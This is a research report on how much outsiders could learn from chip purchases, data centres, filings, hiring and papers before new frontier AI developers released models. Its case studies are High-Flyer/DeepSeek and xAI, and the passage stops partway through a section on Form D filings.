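# How visible new frontier AI developers were before their first major models

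## Frontier AI developers and the traces they leave

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable in the world when it comes out. A general-purpose model can summarise a contract, write computer code or answer a question about chemistry, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did a single job. Only a handful of organisations build frontier models, but newcomers keep joining them. An *entrant* is an organisation that sets out to build frontier models and has not yet released one. It must find money, chips, researchers and data long before it has a product, and each of these can leave a dated record, such as a company filing, a building permit, a job advertisement or a paper. This report examines how much an attentive outsider could have learned from such records, and how early.

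Governments care how early they can spot new frontier developers partly because some of the precautions they favour come before release. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the sixteen original signatories promised to assess severe risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. A government can ask this only of companies it knows about. Rivalry between states is another reason. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), yet the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of January 2025 surprised many Western observers.

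The word "frontier" has no settled meaning. Some definitions are based on relative capability, some add risk, and some are based on the computing power used in training, according to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), which also records the view that the term is hype. Under the Seoul commitments, a frontier system must "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", which, read strictly, includes only the most capable model and any that equal it. The looser definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) allows a lag of up to a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

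Capability can be tested only once a model exists. A threshold based on training compute can apply earlier, because one can estimate the compute in advance and the people who run the computing facility may be able to confirm it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) includes both advantages, along with the objection that training compute predicts risk poorly. Capability is still the better criterion for a study of newcomers, because a compute threshold would miss a company that built a frontier model with unusually little computing power.

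### What building a model takes

Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text and other data. In *pre-training*, they run this data through a neural network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, until it has learned the patterns in the data. In *post-training*, they use a narrower set of examples and feedback to adapt the model to particular uses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

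Outsiders have tried harder to count chips than any other input. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database starts from that revenue and divides by estimated prices, because sellers mostly keep exact numbers private. Customs records help show where the chips go. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These totals do not identify individual buyers, and the buyer may not be the developer. Most frontier developers rent the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *Overview* of chip ownership points out, so the purchase appears under the owner's name. A large stock of chips also does not show that its holder is a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-supplied developers together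 probably had access to less than half of the world's total.

The large data centres that house AI chips are hard to hide. Free satellite images show land clearing and new roofs, while sharper commercial images show the cooling units and backup generators that distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Diesel generators usually need an air quality permit, which many American local governments post online, often with the facility's address, blueprints and owner. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database describes how researchers combine these sources. It also notes that the tenant often remains unknown, because AI companies' rental deals for a given site are often secret. On 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Some of the better information is available only for sale. The analysis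 firm SemiAnalysis, for example, sells its satellite-based model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

A developer's funding can appear in company registers, securities filings and the press. Founders often announce funding rounds themselves because the publicity helps them recruit. Companies disclose the most about their finances when they sell shares to the public, as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai did in January 2026. Epoch AI used their listing documents to work out that Z.ai had spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, including $183 million on computing for research and development, against revenue of $27 million. Both companies already had models on the market by then, so the documents came too late to serve as early warning. Young private companies publish nothing comparable,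 and outsiders mostly know only what the companies or their investors choose to disclose.

Researchers are visible to one another because they put their names and employers on papers, they change jobs, and the companies that want them advertise. Job advertisements are public but disappear once the post is filled, so an archive of them is useful. The daily archive in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* covers only Anthropic and OpenAI, whose ambitions are already well known. Data probably leaves the faintest trace. Web crawlers appear in the access logs of the sites they visit, but normally only the sites' operators can read those logs, and a crawler need not carry its owner's real name. A publisher may announce that it has licensed its archive, and contract workers who label examples know something about what they are labelling, though perhaps not for whom.

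### Counting operations and chips

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models a short rule gives a good approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments into which developers split their text. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the 6 comes from. Passing one token forward through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 operations. Working backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4. If the developer goes through the data more than once, every pass counts. In "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters count. A model with 100 billion parameters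 and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Before a release, outsiders seldom know either number. They can instead estimate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed the run achieves, typically 30% to 50%. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would train the model just described in about eighteen days. Passing California's threshold of 10^26 operations in ninety days would take about 33,000. Buying that many would be difficult to keep quiet, as the chips alone would cost more than $900 million at $28,000 each, roughly Epoch AI's central estimate of the H100's price in 2024.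 Renting them for the ninety days might never become public, and would cost between $105 million and $210 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu (2026) assume for a closely related chip in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

This kind of arithmetic gives an upper limit on what an entrant could train, usually well above what it actually trains. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, artificially generated training data and models that were never released. A follower may be able to skip some of that exploration by learning from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher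 share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and data from three companies with wide error margins can't settle the question. Even after a release, Epoch AI treats its compute estimates for models whose makers disclose little as accurate only to within a factor of about 31 in either direction. The link between compute and quality has also weakened, since developers now gain more than they used to from post-training and from letting a finished model calculate for longer before it answers.

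Chips differ in speed, so a count alone is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts usually convert each stock into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion relies on manufacturers' specifications, which can differ from real performance, but it is convenient for stocks that nobody can count chip by chip. For example, Epoch AI estimates that computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s was smuggled into China up to the end of 2025, and the width of that range suggests how much can escape official records.

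### Visible, noticed, informative

A *public signal* is a dated trace that an outsider could have found at the time. Here, a signal was *noticed* only if an outside observer recorded it, before the model appeared, as a sign of frontier development. Whether a signal existed, whether anyone noticed it, and whether it showed how good the model would be are three separate questions. People often confuse them, usually by finding an old document and concluding that the world had been warned.

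A hypothetical firm that makes warehouse software applies in March for a permit for forty backup generators on the edge of a small town. The county posts the application online, but nobody outside the county reads it. In September the firm advertises for engineers with pre-training experience, and a technology newsletter reports that it plans to build a large language model. A dozen firms with mediocre models have placed advertisements just like it, so the advertisement doesn't show how good this model will be. Over the winter, the firm's engineers find in small trials that a new training method halves the computing power they need. The firm never publishes these results, which are the only evidence that its model will be unusually good.

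Suppose the firm releases a model the following February that attracts little interest, and a much better one in November. The February model is its *first model*, the first general-purpose model that an entrant trained itself and showed to the public. The November model is its *first competitive model*, the first that independent tests placed near the top at its release. *Lead time* is the interval between a chosen public signal and a chosen release. It is twenty months from the permit to the competitive model but only five from the advertisement to the first model, so a lead time means little unless both endpoints are given. A long lead time doesn't prove there was useful warning, because the interval is the same whether or not anyone noticed the signal.

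### Kinds of evidence and their biases

Much of the evidence about entrants comes from reconstructed cases, in which a researcher starts from a company that is now well known and works back through filings, papers and permits to see what was public and when. This method is good at establishing that a signal existed, but it is prone to *hindsight bias*, the tendency of signals to look clearer once the outcome is known. The generator permit looks like an announcement to a reader who knows about the November model, but in March it was one of many such permits. The best protection against this bias is to check what else looked the same on that day.

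Writing from the time, such as dated newsletters, news reports and analysts' notes, is free of that distortion and is the only direct evidence that somebody noticed. A lack of such writing is weaker evidence that nobody did, because an investor or an intelligence service may have known a great deal and published none of it.

Using datasets only partly avoids the problem of starting from well-known names, because compilers have to choose where to look. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) draws on 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, whoever owned them. But when Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it exhaustively reviewed the releases of seven developers already known to have enough hardware, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, and looked only briefly at the other organisations in its database. It also checked test leaderboards and download counts, which can reveal a new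 developer only after its model is out. This was a sensible use of limited time, but it gave the least attention to the companies that matter most for early warning.

Forecasts of model counts can give reason to expect new developers but don't identify who they will be. Epoch AI, for example, extrapolated past growth to project around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

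In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate how likely different kinds of monitoring would be to find a hidden project. They expect tracking chips to work more reliably than searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites. They also rate whistleblowers and interviews highly. These rough estimates assume a well-resourced state that wants to hide its project. An ordinary start-up is probably much easier to find, because it wants to attract investors and recruits.

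*Selection bias* affects reconstructed cases most of all, because researchers study the famous successes and forget the failures. Suppose that five entrants reached the frontier after buying chips by the thousand, and that forty-five other companies bought as many but never reached it. Only one in ten buyers became a frontier developer, but the purchase would look like a perfect predictor to a researcher who studied only the five successes. Estimates of lead time have a related problem. An entrant that has not yet released a competitive model is a *censored case*, meaning that only the minimum length of its lead time is known. An average that leaves out such cases will tend to understate how long it takes to reach the frontier.

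## High-Flyer's clusters, hiring and papers before DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou whose founders had met at Zhejiang University. As a quantitative fund, High-Flyer uses computer models rather than human managers to choose its trades. It bought AI chips for years before announcing any interest in language models, and it was fairly open about these purchases. Anyone who followed Chinese finance could have known by 2021 that it owned an unusually large computer. The computer's purpose is less clear, and the firm's own people have given different accounts of it.

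### The first cluster

High-Flyer made its first trade chosen by a deep-learning model on 21 October 2016, and by the end of 2017 it used such models in almost all its strategies, according to its own timeline. In 2019 it registered a subsidiary, High-Flyer AI Fundamental Research, and built Fire-Flyer I, a cluster of servers wired together to share one job. The cluster began with 500 GPUs, the graphics processors most developers use to train AI models. By 2020 it had 1,100 and had cost about 200 million yuan, or roughly $29 million. The firm retired it after eighteen months.

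According to the Hong Kong financial site Finet, High-Flyer officially disclosed the cluster's cost and chip count in 2020. In June of that year its chief executive, Lu Zhengzhe, discussed the cluster in an interview, available in English in Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*. He said the firm had spent nearly 200 million yuan on computing over three years, more than half of it on hardware, and was putting about 70% of its annual revenue back into research and development. He also said that its trading models had outgrown ordinary computers, and that with the new cluster his researchers could test strategies faster, train models with far more parameters and process more market data in real time.

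### Ten thousand A100s

The second cluster, Fire-Flyer II, cost 1 billion yuan (about $155 million) and eventually held about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Accounts differ on whether High-Flyer bought the chips in 2020 or 2021. Nvidia introduced the A100 in May 2020, and on 29 January 2021 a Chinese financial news service asked in a headline whether Fire-Flyer II was a match for 760,000 computers, so the planning and perhaps the first orders go back to 2020. The cluster was built in 2021. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the machine by the firm's engineers, gives that date, and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, accepted it when an interviewer put it to him in 2023.

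The cluster probably did not reach its full size until 2022. High-Flyer reports that the cluster ran 1.35 million tasks that year, using 56.74 million GPU-hours, with an average occupancy of at least 96%. Over the year's 8,760 hours, that is an average of about 6,500 chips in use, so the cluster had at most about 6,700 chips on average. In the same entry, the firm says its engineers overcame the physical limits of the first phase and doubled the computing capacity. An and colleagues describe a network of two zones with about 600 eight-chip servers in each. A first zone of about 5,000 chips in 2021 and a second one added during 2022 would fit these figures. High-Flyer may have had the chips in storage before it connected them.

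The design of the servers is better evidence of the firm's intentions than anything its executives said later. Nvidia's own A100 server joins eight chips with very fast direct links called NVLink. These matter most when a model is too large for one chip, because the chips must then keep exchanging partial results. High-Flyer bought the version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot and left the links out. An and colleagues explain that most popular models had fewer than a billion parameters and needed little memory, so the simpler cards were good enough. Each server delivered about 83% of the performance of Nvidia's at 60% of the price. The engineers left room for the links and added them once large language models arrived.

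This is hard to reconcile with Liang's recollection in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-3 had made it clear in 2020 that progress would take a lot of computing power. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and a team planning to build something similar would hardly have based its choice of cards on most models having fewer than one billion. Liang may well have wanted a large computer for open-ended research, but the hardware suggests that he had not yet decided to train a large language model on it.

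### Why a hedge fund might want them

An analyst who came across Fire-Flyer II in 2021 could easily have assumed it was for trading, since High-Flyer traded with neural networks, which need GPUs. On its website, High-Flyer presents the cluster as a platform where its quantitative researchers can test ideas without worrying about computing power or model size, and it describes a store of more than 10 petabytes of market and economic data. The firm could also afford the cluster. According to Xinmin Weekly (2025), it was managing more than 100 billion yuan in August 2021, which made it one of the four best-known quantitative funds in China.

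High-Flyer's rivals were also spending heavily. The China Securities Journal (2021) reported in February that Lingjun, another of the four, had been spending 200 to 300 million yuan a year on recruitment and equipment, including GPUs, and planned to spend a further 500 million in 2021. High-Flyer's billion yuan stood out because it was twice that planned amount and went into a single machine, but rivals were making similar purchases on a smaller scale. By 2020 High-Flyer was also offering deep-learning scientists as much as 2 million yuan a year, which looked ordinary because Chinese funds were competing with Wall Street for the same graduates.

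Even the usage figures for 2022 mostly support the trading explanation. Dividing the hours by the tasks gives an average of 42 GPU-hours, equivalent to eight chips running for a little over five hours. That is typical of many small experiments, whereas DeepSeek's first large language model later took about 600,000 GPU-hours. The average could hide a few very large jobs, but there is no sign of any. However, High-Flyer gave away 15.33 million of the hours, or 27%, for what it called research support, and described this as idle computing power, so it had bought more than its traders needed.

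Liang later rejected the trading explanation. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), his first public interview in more than a decade in business, he said that purely quantitative investing would need only a few cards, and that curiosity about the limits of AI had driven most of the buying. Lu had told investors nearly the opposite three years earlier. Both men had an audience in mind, since Lu was explaining an expense to people whose money he managed and Liang was recruiting for an AI laboratory. Both explanations may be partly true, because a firm can start buying chips for its trading models and continue because its founder likes research. An outsider in 2021 had only Lu's version, and nothing visible contradicted it.

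Financial reporters, meanwhile, were interested in whether High-Flyer, a famous fund, was still good at investing. High-Flyer apologised to its investors for losses at the end of 2021, and in March 2022 it advised some of them to withdraw their money. In February 2023, two months before High-Flyer announced its move into large models, Wang (2023) reported in *幻方杀入赛道投资陷泥沼 量化巨头押注赛道引争议* on four of its funds that followed particular industries, one of which had lost 17% since the previous July.

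### The announcement and the money

High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would build large AI models. Yu dates the announcement to 11 April, and other accounts date it to the 14th. Within days, an executive told the press that the firm would not use the work to trade stocks. High-Flyer named the new organisation DeepSeek in May and registered it as a company on 17 July, so published founding dates vary by several months.

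From then on, High-Flyer's purpose was public. Yu's article of 23 May 2023 reported that the company owned about 10,000 A100s, would train its own models from scratch, and aimed to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Liang told her that DeepSeek would study GPT-4 while trying to replicate it, would not hurry into applications, and expected to publish most of its results. He did nearly all of this. But many Chinese companies were making similar announcements that spring, and Yu herself described many competitors, so it was hard for an observer to single out High-Flyer.

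DeepSeek also started without the publicity of a funding round. Liang had approached venture capital firms, but they wanted a product and a way to sell their shares sooner than he could offer either, so High-Flyer funded the company. When Yu interviewed him again in July 2024, Liang said he had no plans to raise money and that his real problem was the American embargo on advanced chips. DeepSeek completed its first outside round, of $7 billion, only in May 2026, so anyone relying on investment announcements would have found the company sixteen months after its R1 model became famous.

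High-Flyer's finances could even have misled an analyst into expecting it to cut back on an expensive research project with no customers. Its assets under management fell from over 100 billion yuan in 2021 to just over 20 billion in February 2025, according to Yicai Global (2025). But High-Flyer had already paid for its largest known cluster, and Liang put the yearly cost of electricity and maintenance at only about 1% of the hardware's price.

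### Recruits and data

Liang began hiring for the project at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular, about four months before the announcement. The first team included people on loan from High-Flyer. He filled most core technical posts with new graduates or people one or two years out of university, on the principle that ability matters more than experience. He told Yu in 2024 that nobody who worked on the V2 model had come back from a job or degree abroad. The team consisted of recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and others who had graduated a few years earlier.

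This policy removed a signal that observers of American start-ups rely on heavily. When a well-known researcher leaves Google or OpenAI, colleagues notice and journalists write about it, but a 24-year-old who takes a first job in Hangzhou attracts no attention. *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company looked for people born around 1998 with at most five years' experience, and that other Chinese AI laboratories did much the same. DeepSeek's job advertisements were more revealing. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis, reports that some of them promoted access to tens of thousands of GPUs without usage limits. It also describes regular recruitment events at Peking University and Zhejiang University.

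Much less is known about DeepSeek's data, and nearly all of that comes from its own papers. For its first code model, DeepSeek collected public repositories created before February 2023 from GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. For its first general model, it drew on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and removed duplicates across 91 monthly or near-monthly editions. A developer that starts from a public archive doesn't need to run its own large crawler, so website owners would have found little in their access logs. The later reports are vaguer. The V3 report gives the amount of text but not its source.

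Patel and colleagues suspect that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to harvest conversations with its Claude models. If the accusations are right, the evidence was in the private records of DeepSeek's competitors, which outsiders could not see.

### From DeepSeek Coder to R1

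DeepSeek released its first models in November 2023 and has published a technical report with each major one since. The reports are unusually informative for the industry. Readers can use them to estimate training compute fairly precisely, using the rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Chips and time disclosed |
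|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder | 2 November 2023 | up to 33 billion | 2 trillion | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | A100 and H800 clusters |
| DeepSeek LLM | 29 November 2023 | up to 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^23 FLOP | about 300,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens (given later, with V2) |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion, 21 billion active | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | about 173,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens |
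| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,048 H800s, 2.79 million hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | same as V3 | further training of V3 | small beside V3 | none at release |

Coder was a specialised tool for programmers, so DeepSeek LLM counts as the company's first general-purpose model. Its design largely followed that of Meta's openly published Llama models. An easily missed detail in the January 2024 report on Coder is that the team had used a cluster of H800s as well as A100s joined in pairs by NVLink, evidently those of Fire-Flyer II. The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same computing speed but slower links between chips. The United States barred its sale to China in October 2023. DeepSeek had therefore added newer chips to the 10,000 that were already widely known.

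DeepSeek's papers over the following months contained most of the methods that later made it famous. In January 2024 it published a variant of the mixture-of-experts design. Soon afterwards, a paper on mathematics introduced a way to train a model by trial and error that takes less computing power. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training rewards those that score above the group's average, so no second model is needed to judge them. R1 used this method a year later. V2 added multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already processed. Patel and colleagues estimated that this saves about 93% of the memory.

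V2 was so cheap to run that DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens, which Yu puts at about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Larger Chinese companies cut their own prices in response. V3 was arguably the company's first competitive model. Patel and colleagues accept that it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o but note that GPT-4o was by then seven months old. R1, which reasons at length before it answers, performed comparably to OpenAI's o1, announced the previous September.

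The famous cost figure of $5.576 million comes from the V3 report. DeepSeek counted 2.664 million H800-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. It said explicitly that this left out earlier research and experiments. Many readers nevertheless took the figure for the cost of developing V3, and Xinmin Weekly compared it with $78 million for GPT-4o. Patel and colleagues object that this is like taking one line of a parts list for the price of the whole product. They are right, although they attribute the figure to the pre-training run alone and it covers slightly more than that.

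DeepSeek at first disclosed nothing about the computing used for R1. Patel and colleagues thought the omission was deliberate, reasoning that an honest figure would have shown that the company had more chips than people believed. In September 2025, a revised version of the R1 paper in *Nature* reported that R1 took 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000, beyond those used for V3. That is about a twentieth of what V3 took. The figure again excludes failed attempts, but it weakens the suspicion that R1 needed a large hidden cluster.

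### How many chips DeepSeek had

No outsider has established how many chips DeepSeek had when it released R1. The company has confirmed the 2,048 H800s on which it trained V3 and the 10,000 A100s, but its reports do not give a total. Patel and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips: around 10,000 H800s, around 10,000 H100s, and the rest mainly H20s, a much slower model that Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. They estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million. According to them, High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips and used them for trading, serving customers and research.

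A group of Chinese investors and researchers who met on 26 January 2025 thought figures like SemiAnalysis's 50,000 absurd. According to the summary that Schneider and colleagues translated, the group cited public information in counting the 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s, and insisted that DeepSeek had bought nothing in breach of the export rules. The speakers are anonymous and show no special access to the company. SemiAnalysis shares its detailed chip model only with paying clients, so other readers can't check how it reached its figure.

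Converting the two counts to computing speed hardly narrows the gap. An A100 is worth about 0.32 of an H100, and an H20 only about 0.15. The investors' count is therefore about 6,000 H100-equivalents. If the 30,000 chips that Patel and colleagues do not break down were all H20s, their estimate would be about 24,500, or nearly 28,000 with the A100s. With the A100s in both counts, the higher is still about four and a half times the lower.

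DeepSeek could have trained its published models with either estimate of its chip stock. All the training counted in V3's report would have taken 39 days on 3,000 H800s. V2 and V3 together used about 4.2 million H800-hours. Using the shares that Denain and Wu calculated for three other companies as a rough guide, if that was between 9.6% and 22.6% of all the computing DeepSeek used for research and development in 2024, the total was equal to between 2,100 and 5,000 H800s running all year. The chips in the lower estimate, which includes 10,000 older A100s, could supply that. Serving a popular chatbot would need more, and DeepSeek may have owned chips that its papers give no reason to suspect. SemiAnalysis's figure is best treated as an informed estimate that the company's disclosures neither confirm nor rule out.

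### What could be read from the hardware

In raw speed, Fire-Flyer II was capable of training a model of V3's size. An and colleagues measured about 2.2 × 10^14 operations a second on each card in 16-bit arithmetic. At half that rate, 10,000 cards would perform about 8.6 × 10^24 operations in ninety days, about two and a half times what V3 needed. Real performance on such a large model would have been worse, because the cards had little memory and slow connections, and the A100 can't do the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that DeepSeek used to speed up V3. Still, an analyst who made this calculation in 2022 would have concluded that a hedge fund in Hangzhou could train a very large language model if it chose to.

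Yu cites a 2023 count from the business press in which at most five Chinese companies had more than 10,000 GPUs, and all but High-Flyer were large technology firms. A government that kept a list of such owners would have had High-Flyer on it before the announcement of April 2023. This is an advantage of watching chips, and in this case it required no secret information. But the list would have given no reason to think that the fund wanted to build a chatbot, because it had probably not decided to do so when it ordered the machine. The list would also soon have been out of date, because DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which came later and with much less publicity than the A100s.

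Chip counts were least informative about the engineers' skill. On the same type of chip, V2 needed 42.5% fewer GPU hours per trillion training tokens than DeepSeek LLM had needed six months earlier, so each H800 could process about 1.7 times as many tokens per hour. This gain required no change to the building, its power supply or the number of servers. The V2 report, which anyone could download in May 2024, seven months before V3, gave the figure and described how the engineers had achieved it.

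## xAI's filings, chip orders and Memphis site

High-Flyer owned a very large computer for about two years before it announced that it would build language models. By contrast, reporters learned that Elon Musk wanted to build a rival to ChatGPT before he had registered his AI company, xAI. Much of the other public information about xAI came out over the next two years through a company register, a securities filing, a privacy policy and a county's permit files. xAI released its first model, Grok, on 5 November 2023, and Grok 3, its first model to top an independent ranking, on 17 February 2025. The records of its buildings in Memphis all appeared after Grok's release, and some of the best known appeared after Grok 3's.

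### Recruits and a Nevada company

On 27 February 2023 The Information reported that Musk had spent recent weeks approaching researchers about a new laboratory to develop an alternative to ChatGPT. Its sources included two people with direct knowledge of the effort. Musk's choice to lead the laboratory was Igor Babuschkin, a language-model specialist who had just left Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Babuschkin denied in an interview with The Information that the aim was to build a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

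Musk registered X.AI Corp. in Nevada ten days later, on 9 March. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page on the state's online business portal, shows two documents for the company, the articles of incorporation and an initial list of officers. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reports that Musk was the only director, Jared Birchall was secretary, and the company could sell up to 100 million shares. Anyone could have looked this up in March, but the press seems to have found it only on 14 April, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk reportedly seeking to launch AI startup* (2023), the Financial Times reported the same day, citing unnamed sources, that Musk was raising money for a competitor to OpenAI.

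The register entry listed two names, a date and a number of shares. Apart from the letters "AI" in the company's name, it gave no hint of what the business would do. Reporters learned that from people who knew the plan.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, reported on 29 March that Musk had signed it. xAI was then almost three weeks old and still unknown to the public. The letter's wording did not rule out training Grok, which turned out weaker than GPT-4. But an analyst who judged Musk's intentions by his signature would have wrongly concluded that he was unlikely to develop a frontier model. By 18 April, he had told a Fox News interviewer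 that he would launch a ChatGPT rival called "TruthGPT", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023).

### The chip order

Earlier in April, Business Insider had reported that Musk had bought about 10,000 GPUs for a language-model project at Twitter, the social network he had acquired the previous year and later renamed X. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project*, Business Insider's source took the purchase as proof of commitment because Twitter had little other reason to spend so much on chips of that grade. Musk partly confirmed the purchase the same week as the Financial Times report. "Twitter and Tesla are certainly buying GPUs," he told the BBC in an interview quoted by NBC Connecticut, adding that everyone else seemed to be buying them too.

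Outsiders could not tell who owned the chips. Data Center Dynamics noted that Musk might have bought them himself or through Twitter, and expected them to go into one of Twitter's two remaining data centres, in Atlanta and Oregon. None of the early accounts linked the order to X.AI Corp., which was not yet publicly known. A government that kept a list of large chip buyers would probably have recorded Twitter as the buyer.

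The type of chip was also unclear. Data Center Dynamics gave the cost as tens of millions of dollars, or less than $10,000 per chip. H100s cost about $28,000 each a year later, so either Musk had bought an older model, such as the A100 that High-Flyer used, or the estimate was too low. Over two months at 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 A100s would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations and 10,000 H100s about 2 × 10^25. Even the smaller figure is nearly twice what DeepSeek later needed to train V3. An analyst going only by the chip count might therefore have expected xAI's first model to be better than it was.

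### The team and the posts on X

xAI introduced itself on 12 July 2023. Its launch page, xAI (2023), gave the company's goal as understanding "the true nature of the universe", which was no help to anyone wondering what it would build. Two days later Musk was plainer, and called the company "definitely in competition" with OpenAI in a live audio discussion that McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*, reported.

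The list of staff was much more informative than the goal. It named twelve men, including Musk, and most of them had worked at Google or DeepMind, according to Fortune (2023). Babuschkin was on it, five months after the first report about him, as was Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto, who co-invented Adam, a method of adjusting a network's parameters that is widely used in the industry. According to the launch page, team members had also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A specialist could have concluded from this that the group knew how to train a large model. DeepSeek, which was hiring new graduates in Hangzhou at about the same time, gave outsiders no comparable evidence.

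xAI also had a source of text that most start-ups lacked. In the July discussion Musk said that the company would train its models on public posts from X. At the end of August X published a new privacy policy, with a clause allowing it to use the information it collected, along with publicly available information, to train AI models. Alex Ivanovs, who writes for the site Stackdiary and had found AI-related changes in the terms of Zoom and Brave, spotted the clause. He suggested that Musk wanted the data for xAI, as TechCrunch reported. Musk replied on 31 August that the company would use only public data and no private messages.

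The clause looks revealing only beside other information. It did not mention xAI, and Ivanovs's earlier finds show that companies with no plans for a frontier model were changing their terms too. He could interpret it because he already knew that Musk owned both companies, and Musk had announced the plan himself six weeks before. The clause also came late, taking effect on 29 September, according to Citi Newsroom, 37 days before Grok appeared. By xAI's account, the company had probably finished its prototype by then.

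That prototype, Grok-0, had 33 billion parameters. xAI trained it after the July announcement, then spent about two months improving on it to produce Grok-1, its first model and the one behind the chatbot. The whole effort took four months. VentureBeat reported that only a limited number of users in the United States could try Grok at first. xAI called Grok-1 a frontier model, but in the company's own tests it lost to GPT-4, though it beat some weaker competitors. According to Fortune (2023), xAI attributed the gap to the larger amounts of data and computing behind the models that did better.

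### Form D and Musk's denials

American companies normally have to register shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, before selling them. Start-ups usually avoid this by selling privately under exemptions in Regulation D. A company that does so must file a short notice, Form D, within fifteen days of the first sale. The SEC's *Filing a Form D Notice* (2024) defines the first sale as the point when an investor becomes irrevocably bound by contract to invest, so the notice can be due before the company has received all the money. The notice becomes public when the company files it.

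The form shows how much the company has sold, how many investors have bought, and any proceeds that will go to insiders, according to the National Law Review. It does not name the investors. A missing form is not good evidence that a company has raised nothing. In 1989 the SEC stopped making the exemption depend on the filing, according to the Federal Register (2008), so a company that fails to file can still keep its exemption.

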